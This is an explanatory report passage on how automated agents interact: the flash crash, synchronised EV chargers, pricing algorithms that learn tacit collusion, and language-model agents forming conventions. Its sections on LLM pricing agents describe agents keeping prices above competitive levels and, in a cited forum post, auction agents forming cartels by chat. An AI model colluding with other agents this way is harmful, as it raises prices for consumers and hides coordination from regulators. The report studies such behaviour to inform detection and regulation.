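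High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold little at any moment, were among the first to buy. Other traders bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This was ordinary arbitrage (profiting from a price difference between two markets), but it also carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

There wasn't enough buying to absorb all the selling. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts and classes the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the bottom, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated earlier, while the price fell further. The trade publication FOW reports in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash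 crash, say regulators* that between 2:32 and 2:45 longer-term investors sold a net 80,000 contracts or so and bought only about 50,000. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

Accenture's share price fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 between 2:46 and 2:50. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically if it falls to a chosen price. These orders are trigger-action rules, and as with rules in a home, one can set off another, because each sale may push the price down to the level that triggers the next order.

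### How far automated traders were to blame

SIPRI cites the crash as a precedent for trouble between AI agents, saying that escalating interactions between high-frequency algorithms contributed to it and that it cost about $1 trillion. That figure is misleading because most of the lost value came back within minutes, although some Accenture shares sold for a cent. The claim about high-frequency algorithms is harder to judge.

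Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash by comparing changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was the same as on the previous three days, but it changed for slower market makers. The high-frequency traders' share of trading dropped from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more than usual.

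This makes it unlikely that the programs suddenly malfunctioned or stopped trading, but it doesn't rule out that they played a part. On normal days, high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell. This pattern could be harmless when there are plenty of other orders but push the price further when there are almost none. Kirilenko and colleagues don't draw causal conclusions from these comparisons, and their data leave out orders that never resulted in a trade.

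In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of letting them go through. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full record of orders, to the millisecond. They found a growing surplus of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, as one would expect from spoofing. But orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices, so they think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they accept the regulators' original explanation. They concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were reacting to those distant orders.

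In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose a different step in the crash, arguing that arbitrage between markets broke down just before prices collapsed and left the big seller with only the buyers in one market. At the worst point, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a gap that arbitrage traders would normally close at once. They describe their evidence as suggestive. They also estimate that the crash cost the seller, the firm blamed in the official account, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen says the true cause is still not understood.

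That may be too pessimistic. The large sale appears in all these accounts, and Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which such a sale in a nervous market produces a crash without any news. How much each group of automated traders contributed to the crash is much less clear, because nobody can rerun the afternoon and the firms' algorithms are secret.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all trading in E-minis for five seconds, without any person deciding to do so. The software pauses a market when a cascade of stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of a trading day.

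When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The fund's algorithm went on selling into the rising market until 2:51.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to supply the missing orders. CME Group has an interest in that conclusion, but a committee that studied the crash also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned, however, that five seconds might be too short if there were major news to digest.

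Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Once they were 90 seconds late, at almost the same moment as the pause, the reporting system started to label them as delayed, and the recovery began immediately. Perhaps traders had pulled out because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, and came back when they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and tenuous, and they accept that the pause may have been necessary for the late reports to get their labels. Because the pause and the labelling came so close together, their timing can't show which one mattered more.

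Five seconds gives a person very little time to work out what is happening. If the pause did end the fall, it probably did so mainly by letting other programs, and people who already had orders ready, act before the next trade.

### Ten thousand chargers

Chargers on the same tariff start together without affecting one another, which matters more to the grid as their number grows.

Suppose 10,000 households have 7 kW chargers and an electricity tariff that becomes cheaper at midnight. Each owner sensibly sets the charger to start then. At midnight demand jumps by

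10,000 × 7 kW = 70,000 kW = 70 MW

Now suppose each car needs two hours of charging and the start times are spread evenly over four hours. Then 2,500 cars start every hour. After two hours 5,000 are charging, and from then on each car that starts replaces one that has finished, so the peak is 35 MW. The cars still use 140 MWh in total, but over six hours instead of two.

To address this, Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if something else has already added an equivalent one or while the charger is providing certain balancing services to the grid. The regulations came into force on 30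 June 2022. They apply to charge points sold in England, Scotland and Wales, according to the charger manufacturer myenergi's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*.

The random delay does little to spread out the demand. If every car charges for two hours, a delay of up to ten minutes still leaves all 10,000 charging together from ten past midnight until two o'clock.

| Start times for the 10,000 cars | Peak demand | Time to reach the peak |
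|---|---|---|
| All at midnight | 70 MW | Immediate |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 70 MW | 10 minutes |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | 70 MW | 30 minutes |
| Even spread over four hours | 35 MW | 2 hours |

With the delay, roughly 17 cars start charging each second, so demand rises by about 7 MW a minute instead of jumping all at once. This gives the grid time to respond, which matters because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. But demand still reaches 70 MW by ten past twelve, which is too much for a local cable that can't carry that load. Halving the peak would require much longer delays, or tariffs that become cheap at different times for different customers.

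The same regulations define peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays. They also provide for default charging hours, during which the charger runs no matter when the owner plugs in the car. These defaults can keep cars from charging during the evening peak, but if thousands of owners leave the factory setting alone, their cars can all start charging at the same time.

All these figures are calculated, not measured. A legal requirement for random delays shows that officials thought a sudden jump was worth preventing, but not that one has happened or how large it was.

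### Telling the mechanisms apart

A useful test is to change the timing and see whether the problem goes away. If profnath had repriced once a week, the book would still have reached $23 million, but more slowly. This was *runaway feedback*: each seller set its price from the other's, and each cycle raised the price. A slower cycle gives people more time to notice, but to stop the growth somebody has to change a multiplier or set a maximum price.

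A *timing conflict* caused Amazon's empty record. If the slow Enactor had reached the main record a little earlier, the fast one would have overwritten plan 10 with plan 50 and the error would have gone unnoticed. A second check at the moment of writing would have prevented the outage, and so would a rule against deleting a plan in use. A random delay could have made things worse, because the trouble started when one Enactor ran late.

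The problem with the chargers is *synchronisation*, in which many services respond to the same signal at the same time. Removing one charger lowers the peak by only 7 kW, whereas removing either bookseller would have ended the price spiral. Random delays work well here because each charger can apply one without information about the others. Synchronisation can turn into feedback if the electricity price responds to demand. The cars would then all charge in the cheapest hour, make it expensive, and perhaps all move to another hour the following night.

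Real incidents often involve more than one mechanism. Amazon's outage began as a timing conflict, and the expired leases then created a feedback loop that outlasted the conflict. In the flash crash, feedback through prices and trading volume may have combined with late information about SPY. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone can lose the ability to achieve a goal through feedback loops, which spoil decisions, or through badly timed actions, which spoil what follows those decisions.

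The mechanisms also differ in how much warning they give. A price that rises 27% a day is obvious to anyone who checks it twice, and a biologist with no access to either seller's software worked out what was happening. A grid operator can tell from the tariff when the chargers will start. The fault in Amazon's software gave no warning, because the Enactors' records looked normal until the night one Enactor ran late.

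## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

The two booksellers' programs each set a price by multiplying the other's price by a fixed number, whether or not anyone was buying. A program that learned from its own profits would have abandoned that strategy long before the book's price reached a million dollars. It might instead have settled on a high price that buyers would still pay, and the other seller's program might have settled there too.

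*Tacit collusion* means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The competitive level is where no seller could earn more today by changing only its own price. Suppose two shops each earn £100 a day at that level, and £200 a day if both charge the monopoly price, the price a single owner of both would choose. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns £300 that day because it takes some of its rival's customers. But if the rival then cuts its price too, and both shops earn £100 a day for the next two days before prices recover, the undercutter makes £500 over the three days instead of the £600 it would have made by keeping its price high.

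Economists call the rival's response a punishment, but the term describes only a pattern in prices, which nobody has to intend. The punishment deters undercutting if the rival notices the cut quickly and the first shop cares about the days that follow. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that software helps rivals notice and respond faster. If the rival matches a cut within an hour instead of a day, the first shop benefits from its lower price for only that hour.

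### How Q-learning works

Much of the research uses *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. For a pricing program, the situation is typically the prices that all sellers charged in the last round, and the action is its own next price.

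After every round, the program corrects the cell for what it has just done:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), in a working paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, write the same rule in symbols:

Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [πₜ + δ max Qₜ(s′, a′)]

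Here s is the situation, a is the action, π is the profit and s′ is the situation that results. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much profit in the next round counts compared with profit now, so a program with δ = 0 ignores the future.

For example, let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.9. Both sellers charged a high price in the last round. The program could earn 1 by staying there, and its estimate for doing so is 10. Its estimate for undercutting is 9. It tries undercutting anyway and earns 1.5. But in the situation that follows, the rival usually cuts its price as well, and the program's best estimate there is only 8. The new estimate for undercutting is

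0.85 × 9 + 0.15 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 8) = 8.955

So the estimate has fallen even though the program earned more than usual that round. The threat of punishment appears in the table only as a lower number in one cell, and nothing there represents a deal with the rival, or even a rival.

The program also has to try prices that look bad, because otherwise it would never find out that an estimate was wrong. It starts by choosing at random and gradually shifts towards the price with the highest estimate. Mathematicians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, this process eventually finds the best policy for a single program in a stable environment. That guarantee doesn't extend to two programs, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

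### Two programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference on collusion between pricing algorithms. The economists simulated a market in which two sellers use programs to price similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.9. In every round, both programs choose at the same time from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

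Each program receives the two prices from the previous round and its own profit. It has no information about how demand depends on price, and it can't send messages. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, so each table has 3,375 cells. A session ended when neither program's preferred response to any pair of previous prices had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings.

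To measure the outcome, they used an index of profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the two shops from earlier earned an average of £185 a day each, the index would be (185 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.85, or 85%. At £100 it would be zero, and at £200 it would be 100%. The index measures extra profit, so 85% doesn't mean customers pay 85% more. Because profit barely changes with price near the monopoly price, programs can collect most of the extra profit while charging noticeably less than a monopolist would.

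Across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation faded, the index ranged from 70% to 90%. It averaged 85% in the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The programs charged one identical, constant price in only 28% of the sessions with that combination. In others, they charged two different constant prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices.

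### Punishment or poor learning

High prices alone don't prove collusion. Two programs might charge too much because neither has learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs without memory or foresight limited output even more than programs that had both. A program can't punish a rival for past actions it can't remember, so at least some of the low output looks like a failure to learn.

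Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether their programs would compete when collusion made no sense. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the index fell to 16%. Much of that may be because the programs had only 15 prices to choose from, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would alone give an index of about 12%. Programs without memory also ended up close to competitive prices.

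In the most direct test, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, made one undercut the other for a single round, and then let both follow the strategies they had learned. In the next round the other program cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the other program's price dropped to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up with less profit than if it had left the price alone.

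When the forced cut was small, both programs set even lower prices in the following round. Punishment explains this better than prices drifting back to a resting point. The programs may later return to high prices because they constantly undercut each other by accident while experimenting, so a strategy that punished every cut permanently would leave both stuck at low prices.

This is good evidence that the programs had learned something economists would recognise as collusion. It isn't perfect, since each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's in only about half the sessions. But on average the programs earned only about 0.2% less than they would have with a best response, a gap too small for poor learning to explain prices that far above the competitive level.

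### Sellers who differ, and the time it takes

The results survived a range of changes to the market.

| Market | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

The number of sellers matters less for these pricing algorithms than it does in many experiments with people. The working paper cites laboratory studies in which two people sometimes keep prices slightly raised, three usually end up near the competitive level, and four or more often go below it. Some later experiments with three or four people have found more coordination.

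A more serious objection is that learning takes unrealistically long. With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take about eight years to complete them, and by then costs, products and competitors would all have changed. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but reply that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete and that firms would presumably train their programs in simulation first.

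Training in advance helps less than one might expect. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 85% to about 20%, because most of what each program had learned was how to coordinate with one particular opponent. The new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time, but they still had to do this learning in the market.

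All the programs in the main experiment also used the same learning method with the same settings. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same kind. Real competitors might use different methods or have a person set some prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations provide rare evidence of how pricing algorithms behave outside simulations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time. Pricing software that its developers advertised as using artificial intelligence became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how the software affected stations' margins, meaning the gap between the retail and the wholesale price.

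The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, describe four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software's release.

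A station with an ambitious new manager might both buy pricing software and raise its margins, so comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. The study therefore estimated the effect of adoption using the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may help its stations install new technology, and its decision shouldn't depend on who manages one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

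Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software, although better software could presumably have helped them too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, a station that adopted it alone should also have benefited.

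An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports that where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The increase began about a year after both had adopted. That delay fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn, and would be odd if the software had come with high prices built in.

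The estimates changed across the three versions of the study. The first, a working paper listed under Assad's name, estimated that margins rose 28% where both stations adopted. The 2021 version also used different signs to identify adopters and counted about 30% of stations as such. But in all three versions, margins don't rise when only one of two stations adopts, and that finding matters more than the exact percentage.

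Assad and colleagues also found that stations in fully adopting markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match a rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations. But stations were classed as adopters partly because they had begun reacting faster to competitors, so some of the change in speed comes from the definition. The definition doesn't explain as easily why the change appeared for cuts and not for rises.

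Evidence from other markets is less consistent. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, while Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. In Germany, a lone adopter made no difference to margins. This needn't conflict with Brown and MacKay's result, because their explanation doesn't require collusion. A slower seller may see little point in cutting its price if it knows that a faster one will immediately undercut it.

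### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need 850,000 rounds of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language-model agents in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw all the prices from each round and the demand for its own product. It was instructed in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer program.

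Pairs of agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Neither instruction would look suspicious to a manager or a regulator. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but with the first, profits came close to those of a monopolist.

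Fish and colleagues also examined what the agents wrote while reasoning about their next price. Agents with the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound a session to an earlier round, replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let it continue. Prices were substantially higher as a result. Inserting passages about undercutting had the opposite effect, according to the summary of the experiments in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). The written reasoning therefore affects prices, though it may not fully explain why an agent chose a particular price.

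"Learning" may be the wrong word. The models' training data include textbooks on competition, so an agent may start with the information that price wars are costly. Fish and colleagues cannot say which part of the training makes the agents keep prices high. People can behave the same way, and the researchers cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while other managers overestimated the profit from undercutting.

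The result also seems to hold for newer models. In a version of the paper dated August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that it holds with GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that it holds when firms differ. They reproduced the basic finding with DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, then varied the agents one feature at a time. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and a "short-sighted" one gave most weight to immediate profit.

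| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
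| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These figures are price increases, so they aren't comparable with the profit-gain index. Most of the differences between agents lowered prices considerably. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Surprisingly, three agents reached higher prices than two, although they took longer. Five agents did not reach lasting coordination during the experiment.

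Both papers can be right. Fish and colleagues show that prices stay above the competitive level under many conditions, and nearly all of the figures from Keppo and colleagues are above zero too. In practice, they disagree about which conditions resemble real markets. Keppo and colleagues argue that real firms differ in patience, data and software, which would make collusion weaker than in the laboratory. That seems right when each firm develops its own system, but it's less reassuring if small shops all buy the same pricing agent and keep its default instructions.

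Nobody has field evidence to settle this yet. Airlines including Delta have started to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues point out that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced much public data.

### Shared software and separate learners

The programs described so far could exchange information only through their prices. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, notes that people use "algorithmic collusion" for several different practices. In a separate case, competitors rely on the same supplier for pricing, and the supplier may collect private information from all of them and use it to recommend prices to each. Lawyers call this arrangement *hub and spoke*, with the supplier as the hub. No program has to discover anything by trial and error, because the information and the advice both pass through one company.

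Either mechanism could explain the German evidence. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which product each station used. Harrington (2024) writes that one supplier's software, from a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, so many neighbouring stations may have had the same program. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that the supplier passed information between them. Two copies of one program can learn separately, and may find it easier to coordinate because they work alike. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities conduct a census of pricing software, which would help distinguish these explanations. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

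Landlords have been central to the US dispute over shared pricing software. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents for apartment buildings. The plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice also sued, in a case that Keppo and colleagues describe as targeting information sharing. In October 2025, California and New York enacted laws on shared pricing software. New York's law covers residential rents. The next month, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would restrict the software's use of competitors' recent private data.

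### Why the law looks for an agreement

Measures against shared data don't apply to two sellers whose programs learn separately from public prices. Tacit collusion isn't illegal in most countries, including the United States and those of Europe. Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this in their 2018 working paper. Policymakers have thought tacit collusion almost impossible for people to achieve, and so difficult to detect that strict enforcement would mostly punish innocent firms. The experiments weaken the first reason, but the second still partly holds.

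Authorities have usually looked for communication between competitors, such as emails or meetings. Some software would leave that kind of evidence. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which language-model agents had an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". The agents in the study by Fish and colleagues had no such channel, and their owners could truthfully deny discussing prices with anyone.

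A court also can't simply ban matching price cuts, because that would prohibit much of what competition law exists to encourage. When a petrol station matches its neighbour's price cut within minutes, drivers get cheaper petrol that afternoon, and it looks like competition. Matching becomes a punishment only because the neighbour expects it and therefore doesn't cut its price in the first place.

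Software does give investigators one advantage over human decisions, which can't be rerun. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its industry. Clark and Ershov propose running such tests before any harm occurs and flagging programs that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Tests of language-model agents would also need to cover their instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that agents were sensitive to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, whereas Fish and colleagues showed that harmless-looking phrases can raise prices. The US Department of Justice has indicated that firms can't plead ignorance. One of its officials, Daniel Glad, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

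Testing one program alone could still miss collusion. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, trained programs lost most of their extra profit as soon as they were paired with an unfamiliar opponent. A regulator who tested a shop's program against a standard rival might therefore see fairly competitive prices, even if the program had been colluding with a nearby shop's program for months. To detect this, the regulator would need both programs, with everything they had learned from each other.

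## How language-model agents form conventions and divide work

Two pricing programs that learn separately can affect each other only through prices, each a single number. A service built on a language model reads and writes ordinary text, so another service can send it almost anything a person could put in an email. Suppose the invented household's grocery agent asks the supermarket's agent for a delivery after nine. The supermarket's agent might reply that the nine o'clock van is full, but that the order could go out with a neighbour's at twenty past. It could make this offer even if neither company had foreseen it or created a data field for it.

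Using text, an agent can ask another for help or hand over part of its task. It can also share what it learns, so a method that took one agent an hour to find may be in use across a whole group a minute later. Agents can leave records too, and others may rely on them after they are out of date. For example, if the grocery agent writes in a calendar entry that the side gate sticks and drivers should use the front door, the calendar assistant may repeat this to a plumber next spring, long after the gate has been fixed.

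This flexibility makes the effect of a message harder to predict. A thermostat can treat a reading only as a temperature, but a language model receives information and instructions in the same form, so one agent can treat another's remark as an order.

### How a group settles on a name

A convention, such as driving on the left, is a pattern that people follow because others do, although a different one would have worked just as well. Researchers use the *naming game* to study how conventions arise. Two randomly chosen members of a group each pick a name for something, and they succeed if the names match.

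Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. Two agents each gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the choices and points from its last five meetings. Its instructions described a two-player game and didn't mention a group, so it had a reason to match its partner but not to seek wider agreement.

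At first, most pairs failed. Several letters then became about equally common before one of them took over. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Each agent's behaviour was fairly simple. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 kept the same letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. A common letter is used in more successful meetings, so agents keep using it.

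Some letters won far more often than others, which would not be expected if they were interchangeable. Sometimes the agents shared a preference from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because nearly every agent picked it initially. But when the choice was between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of their first meetings, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting, the figure was 56.3%, because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q in only 45.1%.

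Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individuals. This bias belongs to the individual agent, so a tester could find it by giving one agent an invented history. But the tester would need to know which histories to try, and those histories come from interaction within the group.

The researchers also tested how easily a group gives up its convention. After everyone had settled on one letter, they added committed agents, which always chose the other. With Llama 3, 2% was enough in one case, or a single agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it took as many as 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories than the others. But the threshold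 clearly depends on both the model and the convention, so results from one group are a poor guide to how easily another can be swayed.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this is spontaneous. They argue that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual outcome. They also object that the naming game's rules make agreement almost automatic, because agents that match discard every other name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, maintain that groups of language models can organise themselves and that researchers can study how.

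The objection about the rules is weaker for the language-model version, in which the prompt shows past meetings but doesn't prescribe how to use them. The objection about training data is harder to dismiss. Groups in the original experiments still reached agreement when the instructions were reworded and random six-character strings replaced the letters, but a model could still have recognised the game. An agent that matches its partner because it has read about coordination games still matches its partner, so the objection matters less for predicting what agents will do in similar games. The behaviour might disappear, though, when a real task doesn't look like a textbook game.

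### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

The naming game rewards agents for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents without that reward. Half the agents started with opinion k and half with opinion z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others and their current opinions, and was asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree. The researchers also swapped the two labels at random so that a model's preference for one letter could not decide the outcome.

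Most of the ten models they tested followed the same formula. Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The probability that the next agent supports the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. Suppose 60% of agents support the first opinion, so m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent supports it with a probability of about 60%, which matches the existing split. If β is 3.75, the probability is about 82%, so the majority tends to grow. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

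A β above 1 produces a lasting majority, but a few agents may keep departing from it. A group of N agents will become unanimous in a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of those models has a group size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely.

| Model | Estimated largest group that can agree |
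|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 |

The evidence is much better for small groups than for large ones. De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 50 agents for each model. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. They ran only one simulation to measure how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a lower bound, because its majority force was still well above the threshold in the largest group they tried.

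*Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, according to Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), but all ten models tested date from 2024 or earlier. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so current models may well do so in even larger ones.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly hold together in an informal group. The comparison favors the agents, because each received a complete and current list of everyone else's opinions, which no person in such a group has. No central authority told the agents what to choose, but they depended on a central record. A designer who wanted less conformity could show each agent fewer of the others' choices.

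De Marzo told Öz that individually well-behaved agents can settle into harmful collective states through conformity alone. The experiment doesn't show this, because neither option was harmful. One of the study's checks suggests that conformity has limits, and that agents may conform most readily when nothing is at stake. When the researchers labelled the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted, and even a unanimous group didn't reliably sway the next agent.

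### Agreement or resemblance

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their own working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Each would probably have chosen that name alone, just as every charger on a tariff starts at midnight whether or not its neighbours do, so the matching names don't show that the agents had agreed on one.

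Agents this similar can do damage without coordinating. Anthropic also had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They checked for free capacity so often, about 30 times a second, that they flooded the system. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got only 117 jobs accepted. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on models from different companies.

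To tell whether agents reached an agreement or merely behave alike, researchers can run them separately and see whether the pattern remains. If 18 out of 30 isolated agents still choose the same name, communication does not explain the match. Another approach is to remove whatever the agents might have in common, as De Marzo and colleagues did by swapping the labels. This is harder to do with prices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, pricing agents with no private channel matched one another's public prices to the penny, perhaps partly because they were the same model.

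Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests statistically whether agents coordinate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes its task. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know one another's numbers or how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

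Identical agents can fail indefinitely to reach a target sum. Suppose the target is 55 and all ten agents propose 5. The sum is 50, which is too low, so they all propose 6. The sum is then 60, which is too high, so they all go back to 5. To reach 55, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

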